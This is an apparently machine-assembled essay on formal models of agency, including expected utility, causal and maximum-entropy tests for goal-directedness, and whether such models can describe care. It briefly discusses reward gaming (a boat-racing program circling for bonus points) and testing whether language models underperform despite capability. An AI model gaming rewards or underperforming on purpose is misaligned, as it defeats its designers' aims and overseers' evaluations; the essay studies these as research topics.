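# Formal models of agency and whether they can describe agents that care about others

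## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A formal model of agency is a mathematical account of what something needs in order to act, which is to represent its surroundings, rank some outcomes above others, and choose on the basis of both. Two accounts are much better developed than the rest: expected utility maximisation, which economists and decision theorists use, and active inference, which comes from neuroscience. Both start from a single agent with its own goals. It is less clear whether either can describe an agent that cares about someone else, and philosophers, economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have raised doubts. An agent here is a system that people can usefully describe as choosing actions because of the outcomes it expects. It cares about another when the other's good or aims motivate it for the other's sake, and not only for its own benefit.

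A parent who gets up at night for a baby is a clear case of care, and the lost sleep is easy to measure. The mothers in *Sleep duration of lactating mothers and its relationship with feeding pattern* slept an average of 8.14 hours a day before pregnancy and 7.02 hours five to seven months after the birth. The share who slept less than seven hours rose from about 12 to 34 per cent. Some of the loss may have been due to discomfort or worry, but the mothers presumably gave up much of that sleep to care for their babies.

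A model that included only the parent's lost hour of sleep would leave out what she gave it up for. To describe her, the model also needs her options (get up or stay in bed), her beliefs about why the baby is crying, the baby's good as something distinct from her own comfort, and a way of weighing that good against her sleep. Arguably it also needs her reason for getting up, since a parent who only wanted quiet would get up too.

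Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, points to features of care that models of bargaining and trade leave out. The carer has resources that the other person lacks, and gives them without expecting a return. On Gopnik's view, a parent also helps the child achieve goals that she sees are different from her own, and perhaps in conflict with them, rather than simply adding those goals to her own utilities. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, offers this as an observation about parents, partners and friends, not as a theorem. A defender of expected utility can reply that a utility function may range over any outcome, including another person's success. Who is right depends largely on what utility is.

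### Belief, utility and expected utility

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences. A belief is a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is that something is true. Suppose the parent wakes at two in the morning to a whimper. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to the baby being hungry and 0.4 to it only fussing, in which case it will settle by itself. A utility function represents her preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. Say she gives 10 to staying in bed while the baby settles, 6 to feeding a hungry baby, 4 to getting up for nothing, and 0 to staying in bed while a hungry baby cries. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

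| | Baby is hungry (0.6) | Baby is only fussing (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get up | 6 | 4 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 |
| Stay in bed | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |

So she gets up. If she had put the chance of hunger at 0.4, the sums would have been 4.8 and 6, and she would have stayed where she was, with the same preferences but a different belief. The two sums are equal when the chance of hunger is exactly one half.

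*‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue between two researchers, gives the claim in its standard form. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then some utility function represents those preferences, and the agent behaves as if it were maximising that function's expected value. This doesn't require parents to actually do the calculation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

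The word "utility" is confusing here because economists have also used it to mean welfare. In the theorem's sense, if a parent prefers getting up, then getting up has the higher utility, even if it makes her feel worse all the next day. Each number in the table also covers two people. The 6 is for a fed baby and a tired adult together, and it doesn't show how much is for the baby's sake.

Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both serve to make observations fit the agent's model of the world. The agent can either revise the model or change the world. Goals are represented as strong expectations. In an example from *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, people expect to be adequately hydrated and drink to stay that way. The relation between active inference and expected utility theory is disputed. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), active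 inference includes the principles of expected utility theory along with an account of when to explore. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, presents several examples against that claim.

### Why it matters whether something is an agent

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that definitions of agency vary, as do the purposes for which people introduce them. They list seven capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser degree, instead of looking for one correct definition. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the others without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has a small degree of agency, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. A grain of sand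 in the current has none, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

People want such a score for at least three reasons, and one score may not serve them all.

One use of the concept of agency is prediction. Asking what the larva is after helps predict where it will go next. For this purpose, it is an agent if assuming it has goals predicts its behavior better, or with less work, than working through its mechanism. This implies nothing about what is inside it. The essay *Agency is not a natural kind* grants that agency is among the most predictively useful ideas people have, but holds that it is a lens through which we view what is, in humans, a tangle of impulses, emotions and heuristics. A commenter on the essay replies that a concept so useful to science is as respectable as most concepts in biology. The disagreement hardly matters for prediction, because the concept can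 improve forecasts either way.

Whether a system is dangerous or useful depends on whether it can keep reaching its goal when circumstances change. An alarm clock can't. We can predict it perfectly by assuming that it "wants" to ring at seven, but if someone takes out the battery, it does nothing about it. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats agency as this ability to adapt to interventions, which comes in degrees and works at different speeds. Someone who feels cold can reach for a coat at once, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. Chai and Railton trace both the usefulness and the risk to the system's freedom to choose how it reaches its goal. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and leaves the turns to the car, which makes the taxi useful but also takes it out of the passenger's control.

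Treating something as an agent can still help people handle it safely, even if it has no aims. *Agency is not a natural kind* recounts the physicist Leo Szilard's sound advice to workers on the Manhattan Project, which was to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them.

A third reason is to settle the moral question of whether others should take a thing's aims, or its good, into account. What matters here seems to be whether things can go well or badly *for* it, which neither predictability nor adaptability guarantees. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, adapts to whatever its opponent does, but few people would feel obliged to let it win. A newborn cannot plan, yet its good counts for as much as anyone's. Care therefore requires different properties of the two parties: the carer must be able to act on beliefs about someone else, while the recipient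 must have a good but may barely be an agent yet. Gopnik describes a parent's work as turning a creature that cannot make its own decisions into one that can.

### What a model is adequate for

A model of agency may describe what agents do, state what it would be rational for them to do, or serve as a design for building an agent. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. Christian (2025) gives an example in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*. The economist Joshua Gans promised his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and soon found her force-feeding the boy water. A model of her as a maximiser of expected dollars describes her behaviour very well, and her reasoning is hard to fault given what she was after, but the scheme failed as a design for a helpful sister. Christian compares this to a boat-racing program whose designer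 rewarded it for points in the game, and which left the course to circle a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing.

The two speakers in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* disagree about expected utility partly because they want different things from it. One suggests that the theory may be an ideal worth approaching even if nobody attains it, or an idealisation like the ideal gas in physics, which is roughly true of many systems and can be corrected for each. The other wants to know how beliefs and values are realised in actual agents and how they develop, and complains that expected utility theory does not address this. The second speaker also complains that people infer an agent's values from its choices, then use those values to explain the same choices. This is a fair objection to the theory as an account of how agents work. If an observer arrived at the 5.2 in the table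 by watching the parent get up, then "she got up because getting up was worth 5.2 to her" is no explanation. But the objection leaves open whether a parent with those beliefs and preferences would be right to get up.

Gopnik makes a related distinction between causal and normative claims. Calories that go into a mammal's milk are lost to the mother, and genetic, neural and hormonal mechanisms have evolved that lead mothers to put their young first despite this conflict. An accurate model of those mechanisms would explain why the parent gets up, but it would not show that she ought to, just as an evolutionary account of aggression does not justify aggression.

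### Four questions for any model

Can the model represent an agent who may be wrong about what is good for another? The parent in the table is unsure whether the baby is hungry, which is uncertainty about a fact. She might also be wrong about what is good for the baby, such as whether it benefits from having someone come at every whimper. The table cannot represent that possibility, because her utilities already assume that her view is right. This concern comes from the study of care. In their *Introduction* to a collection on the social science of caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) distinguish the objective well-being of the person cared for, that person's own view of their interests, and their autonomy. These can conflict, as when an ageing father insists on meals that are bad for him.

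Christian finds the same difficulty in computing. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what a person does, infers their apparent goal, and adopts it. The machine must keep track of whose goal it is, so that a robot that sees someone reach for a cup of coffee fetches it for them and not for itself. Even then, Christian points out, a machine that adopts the apparent goals of a compulsive gambler becomes an enabler. He lists several grounds on which a carer might refuse a request, including the wishes of the person's future self and a more objective notion of well-being, but does not settle on one. Whichever ground is right, a model of care must allow that what is good for a person can differ from what they choose and from what the carer thinks is good for them.

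The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's work raises another question, which is whether the model can distinguish care from self-interest that depends on how the other person is doing. Suppose three parents have the same table, with the same numbers, and all get up for the baby. The first gets up because the noise keeps her awake. The second suffers when the baby suffers and feels better once it is content, which Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, calls sympathy. The third knows she would feel better with earplugs in but gets up anyway, which Sen calls commitment. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* quotes him as saying that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Peacock, in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the motivating reason, not in how much welfare the person expects. If so, a model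 that includes only choices and expected welfare cannot distinguish them.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research on the theory of agency, worries about what happens to people's separate interests when a model merges them. Suppose two parents have eight hours of sleep to divide, and a model scores each division by the average of their hours. Four hours each then scores no better than eight for one and none for the other. The first hour of sleep is surely worth more than the eighth, and a scale that reflected this would favour sharing, but only because sharing produced more total benefit. The average still wouldn't represent the fact that each parent has their own claim to sleep.

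Jan Kulveit, who works on agents made up of other agents, would like a formalism that can describe a whole as kind to its parts. He has in mind companies and their departments, and also single people, who deal with their conflicting desires in different ways. Some suppress the losing desire altogether. Others try to reach terms that every part of them could trust. A parent who gets up at two in the morning might suppress her wish to rest, or come to terms with it by promising rest in the afternoon, and the table is the same in both cases. To express the difference, a model would have to represent that wish as a small agent inside the larger one, or at least as something the larger agent can treat well or badly.

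## Tests for whether a system is an agent

An agent can be defined as anything that people can usefully describe as choosing actions for their expected outcomes, but this definition doesn't specify how useful the description must be, or to whom. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several tests to settle this by calculation or experiment. Some measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, and others examine what the system would do if its actions had different effects. The tests give conflicting results for some ordinary cases, and most provide little information about whose good a system is pursuing.

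### The intentional stance

All of these proposals draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can reason from the laws of physics and the thing's construction (the physical stance), from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett held that people are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

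*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves open why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo and played well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

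### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" explanation is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action for reaching it. The observer averages over many possible rules and many possible goals, giving each a weight in advance. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour on the device explanations, and G its probability on the agent explanations. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

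probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

so that if G is three times D, the answer is three quarters.

One experiment compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. The agents had one of four goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to lead there.

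The result depends heavily on which explanations the observer considers. In one run the triangle started towards one balloon, then turned and went to another. If agents could have only one goal, the device explanation fitted better, but once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation fitted much better. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. Both explanations predicted the moves poorly, but the calculation compared only those two.

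The result also depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing time could turn any agent explanation into a device explanation by adding a single program, of fixed length, that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The device explanation would then never be much less probable than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising explanations that take long to compute. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

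### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions given what it observes) if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. The paper argues against tests that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but nobody would say that it is trying to, and it would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe.

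"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse standing on the middle square of three. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3, so it should go right. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

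The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but for different reasons. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice, which mattered only as an obstacle. The cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so no later benefit can explain the mouse's interest in it. Kenton and colleagues call the link from the cheese to the mouse's policy "terminal", and describe such links as picking out what an agent cares about for its own sake. To find them, an experimenter disconnects a variable from all its later effects and checks whether the agent's policy still responds to changes in it.

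The same method could help distinguish the motives of the parents who all get up at night for a crying baby. An experimenter could fit a soundproof door and a light that comes on when the baby is hungry. A parent who then stays in bed was getting up for quiet, while one who still gets up wanted something more than quiet. It would be much harder to test a parent who gets up because the baby's distress makes her miserable, since the experimenter would have to stop her feeling miserable without changing anything else about her. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If hunger were added to the model of the mouse, the cheese might turn out to be only a means of relieving it.

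The causal test implies, oddly, that a thermostat isn't an agent but that a thermostat together with its design process is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained through rewards, which would adopt a new policy only after retraining. AlphaGo's network therefore isn't an agent once its training is over, although the intentional stance suits it very well. Kenton and colleagues regard this result as an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever produced them. But a fixed program may not need retraining to adapt. If someone tells a language model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may well press the other one.

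*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the causal test. "Functional" here means that the definition concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

To apply the causal test, a modeller has to decide which variables count as "mechanisms", meaning settings that fix how other variables depend on one another, such as the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same mouse can be modelled with or without these variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the model that includes them. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of degree, in which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises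 that function.

For this, they need to know what an imperfect agent with a given goal would do. Their answer is to take a level of success and find the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. They do this for every possible level of success, then keep whichever policy best predicts the actual behaviour. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

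probability of action *a* = exp(β × *U*(*a*)) / sum of exp(β × *U*(*b*)) over all actions *b*

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the best action becomes nearly certain. An agent like this is a soft maximiser.

Take a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.9. Let utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. To score a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and average over the mouse's behaviour. A prediction that the mouse takes the cheese with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. A coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Other soft maximisers do worse than the one that matches the mouse:

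| Predicted chance of taking the cheese | Average log probability | Gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | −0.47 | 0.22 |

The best-fitting β is ln 3, about 1.1, and the mouse's score is the gain at that point, about 0.37 nats. (A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.) If the mouse took the cheese on nine of ten trips, the soft maximiser would be about 40 times as likely as a coin to produce that record. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse succeeds with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19. A mouse that never fails scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions.

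Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't affect the score, nor should it, since neither changes what the agent prefers. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten also scores 0.37, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure could easily be changed to give such a mouse a negative score.

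MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated grid where an agent must get past a cliff in a wind to reach a goal square. Scores can be much larger here because they add up over many decisions. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent always went for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal.

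### A goal that benefits someone else

Now suppose that whenever the mouse reaches the cheese, the cheese drops through a hatch to a companion. The mouse gets nothing, but still goes there nine times out of ten. Set utility at 1 if the companion eats and −1 if it doesn't. The numbers are the same as before, so the mouse again scores 0.37. If we measure it against its own eating, which it can no longer affect, it scores zero. So the measure can distinguish the companion's eating from the mouse's own, but a score of 0.37 doesn't show that the mouse wants the companion to eat for the companion's sake.

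The mouse might be feeding its companion as an investment. Suppose the well-fed companion grooms the mouse the next day, and the mouse can affect the grooming only through the meal. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem which implies that the mouse is then at least as goal-directed towards the meal as towards the grooming, if we allow any utility function over each. They call goals like the meal "pseudo-terminal". The result is useful to them because an observer who suspects that a system has a distant goal can look for evidence in its nearer ones. It is a drawback for anyone interested in care, because generosity and investment can produce the same score.

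The causal test does better here. An experimenter could have the companion groom the mouse whether or not the companion had eaten, let the mouse learn this, and then see whether the mouse still adapted when the route to the companion's meal changed. But the experiment must separate the meal from all its benefits to the mouse, which is rarely possible with people.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

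Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure involve unusual mazes. In one, there is no cheese to find. In another, the mouse's goal is to "collect" a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it turns. The measure gives zero in both mazes because no policy does better than moving at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This objection seems to misread the score. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, and watching a mouse in a maze without cheese provides no evidence that it is after cheese.

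Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or just something yellow. An experimenter can rule out some of these by offering a yellow sponge, but other possibilities will always remain. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their scores depend heavily on the choice of variables. If we take a system's own actions as the outcome, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, so scoring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative.

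Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If both want the same cheese, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from it has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on how the other decides. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation for the study of care, because a parent's decision to help may depend on what the child is trying to do, and the child may try different things if it expects help.

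Tests of language models also need to distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method for this that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. The experimenters first estimate a model's relevant capabilities in controlled settings. They then work out how well it could do on a larger task if it used those capabilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. Suppose two models each finish a task 60 per cent of the time. If the first should be able to finish it 80 per cent of the time and the second only 60 per cent, then only the second is using its capabilities fully.

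Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal cannot be identified from them. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because sorting points into two classes is much less like a goal than finding cheese is. They also concede that their choice of classifier may explain the result, although two types of classifier failed.

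They recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They think existing measures still have some value, but that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system.

### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue more generally that deciding whether a system has any of these properties first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

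Where a system ends and its surroundings begin can depend on how we look at it. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Another test is whether a system is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hit it, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what their procedure finds depends on the variables in the model. Goals are too easy to find. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Even a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. A program that always turns left at a wall and right at a door is adaptive if any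 change in output counts, but not if we regard it as following a single fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame and conclude that agency is always relative to such a frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

Abel and colleagues' examples show that agency is relative to a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but we have good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. Someone with a definite purpose can often say why one boundary or set of variables suits it better than another, and within that frame there may be a clear answer to whether the system is an agent.

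### The dispute over natural kinds

In the essay that described agency as a lens, the author denies that agency is a "natural kind", meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just people's interests. The author draws on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, on which questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts. Likewise, the author suggests that questions about a system's agency are really questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them, and that "agent" is a convenient summary that may mislead when people extend it from humans to machines.

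The main worry about treating agents as a natural kind is that people start to think that real agents maximise utility and that humans are defective versions of them. The usual argument for this view is the money pump, in which someone with inconsistent preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where they began. One reply is that such arguments assume completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who regards being a good writer and being a good lawyer as only roughly comparable may do neither. They can still avoid exploitation by refusing to give up their current career for anything that isn't strictly better.

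One commenter objected that this is a criticism of utility maximisation, not of agency, since other accounts of agency exist, including active inference and accounts that drop one of the axioms. The commenter had given talks on agency without mentioning utility theory. The author conceded that the focus might be misplaced and that the arguments concern rationality, but suspected that people often assume agents will inevitably try to become rational. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept for any animal that moves, senses and manipulates things. They also doubted that a utility function could describe a real person's behaviour without being enormously complicated, or fit it exactly even then.

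The commenters seem right about the concept of agency, but their criticism applies more strongly to the formal tests. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues represent goals as utility functions. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't mention utility, but their proof that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that agents maximise it. The person who would refuse to swap writing for law, and would equally have refused to swap law for writing, is completely predictable. But if they are equally likely to start in either career, no utility function over careers alone predicts their choices better than a coin toss, so their maximum entropy goal-directedness towards careers is zero.

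### Prediction, control and moral concern

The comparison of agents with devices and the maximum entropy score work well for someone who only wants to predict a system, since both measure how much a goal improves predictions. Their answers depend on a frame, but this does little harm because that person knows which outcomes they want to predict. However, the answers hold only for conditions like those already observed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different situations.

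Control, by contrast, depends on how a system responds when people change something, perhaps to stop it. The causal test addresses this directly, but people must first choose which system to test. A frozen program may fail even if the company that keeps retraining it passes. (When a group counts as a single agent is a separate question.) Passing also doesn't show that a system can do much. The mouse passes, although it threatens no one. A measure of how far a system's actions can influence its future, such as empowerment, would be a better guide to what it can do.

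None of the tests shows whether a system's aims, or what is good for it, should matter to others. They were designed to detect the pursuit of goals. A newborn would score close to zero for most outcomes one might choose, but what is good for it still matters. The companion under the hatch only eats what arrives, so it has no score at all, though the meal is good for it.

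## An expected utility maximiser that values another person's good

Expected utility theory can describe a mouse that works to feed its companion and people who want good things for each other. Whether this is enough for an account of care depends on what the axioms require and what happens when someone tries to include another person's good in the utility function.

### The axioms and the theorem

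A lottery, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N, and the same goes for indifference.
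- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between having M and having L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance of L to an equal chance of M, when the alternative in both cases is the same third lottery N.

An agent meets all four exactly when there is a function *u* over outcomes such that, of any two lotteries, it prefers the one with the higher expected *u*. The zero and unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with the mouse's utilities.

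The example of the parent who wakes to a whimper shows how the proof works. Her best outcome, staying in bed while the baby settles by itself, has a utility of 10. Her worst, staying in bed while a hungry baby cries, has a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is exactly as good to her as feeding a hungry baby. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, feeding a hungry baby has a utility of 6. Getting up for nothing has a utility of 4 because she finds it as good as a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome.

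Independence then lets us replace each outcome with its matching gamble. If she gets up, she has a 0.6 chance of feeding a hungry baby and a 0.4 chance of getting up for nothing. To her, that is as good as a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 chance of the best outcome. Staying in bed gives her only a 0.4 chance of that outcome, so she gets up. The same replacement works for any lottery, however many outcomes it has.

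The four conditions don't restrict whose outcomes an agent can value. They rule out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but they allow an agent to be selfless. (Philosophers do dispute completeness and independence, particularly for groups.) The theory therefore doesn't require selfishness. A utility function can include another person's good, but how it does so matters a great deal. Because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary, "I give your utility half the weight of mine" has no meaning until someone fixes a unit for each of us.

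### A dislike of unequal outcomes

Economists who study laboratory games usually measure everything in money, which takes care of the units. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If *x* is a person's own money and *y* is the other player's, then

*U* = *x* − α(*y* − *x*) when the other has more

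*U* = *x* − β(*x* − *y*) when the other has less

where α measures how much the person minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With a β of 1, a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

Suppose someone has ten dollars to divide with a stranger, who must accept whatever share they are given. When α is 1, the utilities are as follows.

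| Keeps | Gives | Utility if β = 0.4 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

Each dollar given costs the giver a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the giver's utility changes by 2β − 1. A person with β below one half therefore keeps everything, and one with β above one half gives exactly half. Nobody in this model strictly prefers to give two dollars, though real people do give such amounts. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the dislike of being ahead does not seem to be linear for a fair number of people in these experiments.

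In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. A stranger with an α of 1 values an offer of *s* dollars at *s* − (10 − 2*s*), or 3*s* − 10, and so refuses anything under $3.33. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, most offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, almost none were below 20 per cent, and people often rejected low offers. The pattern held even in Indonesia, where the sum was worth three months' income to the players.

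A generous offer in this game is poor evidence of care, because a selfish proposer will also make a generous offer if he expects a low one to be refused. Selfish behaviour is also poor evidence that a player doesn't care about others. Fehr and Schmidt show that, in some competitive markets, one purely selfish player can lead many players who strongly dislike inequality to act as selfishly as he does.

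The function is also a strange model of care, since the other person's money has positive value only while that person has less than the agent. An agent with an α of 4 who has less than the other person would pay a dollar to make them lose $1.25. Under this function, a mother whose grown daughter earned more than she did would want the daughter to take a pay cut. Fehr and Schmidt were describing strangers who come into a laboratory as equals and know nothing about each other, not families.

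### Utilities that depend on each other

A more direct way to model affection is to let one person's utility rise with the other's. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* presents a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other, and who wear flimsy clothing and have "abdominal hedonimeters". Presumably each can see how happy the other is. Let *x* be what Romeo gets from his own spaghetti and *y* what Juliet gets from hers, and let *a* and *b* be the weights they give to each other's happiness. Their utilities are

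*A* = *x* + *aB*

*B* = *y* + *bA*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *A* = *x* + *ay* + *abA*, and so

*A* = (*x* + *ay*) / (1 − *ab*)

*B* = (*y* + *bx*) / (1 − *ab*)

If *x* is 10, *y* is 4 and the weights *a* and *b* are both one half, Romeo's utility is 12 / 0.75 = 16 and Juliet's is 9 / 0.75 = 12. When Romeo gets one more unit of pleasure from his spaghetti, Juliet gains half a unit from seeing it, which gives Romeo another quarter, and so on. His total gain is 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + ... = 1 / (1 − *ab*), or about 1.33.

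The post *Taking into account another's preferences* arrives at the same solution, and describes it as puzzling that Romeo can maximise his utility by maximising *x* + *ay*, which doesn't include *b*, the measure of how much Juliet cares about him. Her affection does affect how happy he ends up, but it multiplies the benefit of his own plate and the benefit of hers by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how he would divide the spaghetti.

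All this works only while *ab* is less than 1. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects examples of what can go wrong otherwise, several from the economist David Pearce. If both weights are 1, the equations require *x* + *y* to be zero, so they have no solution when either person has any spaghetti to enjoy. If both weights are 2, the equations have a solution, but it is absurd. With the same 10 and 4 as before, Romeo's utility is −6 and Juliet's is −8, and an extra plate for either makes both worse off. Adding up the effects step by step gives no answer either, because each round of shared pleasure is larger than the last and the total keeps growing.

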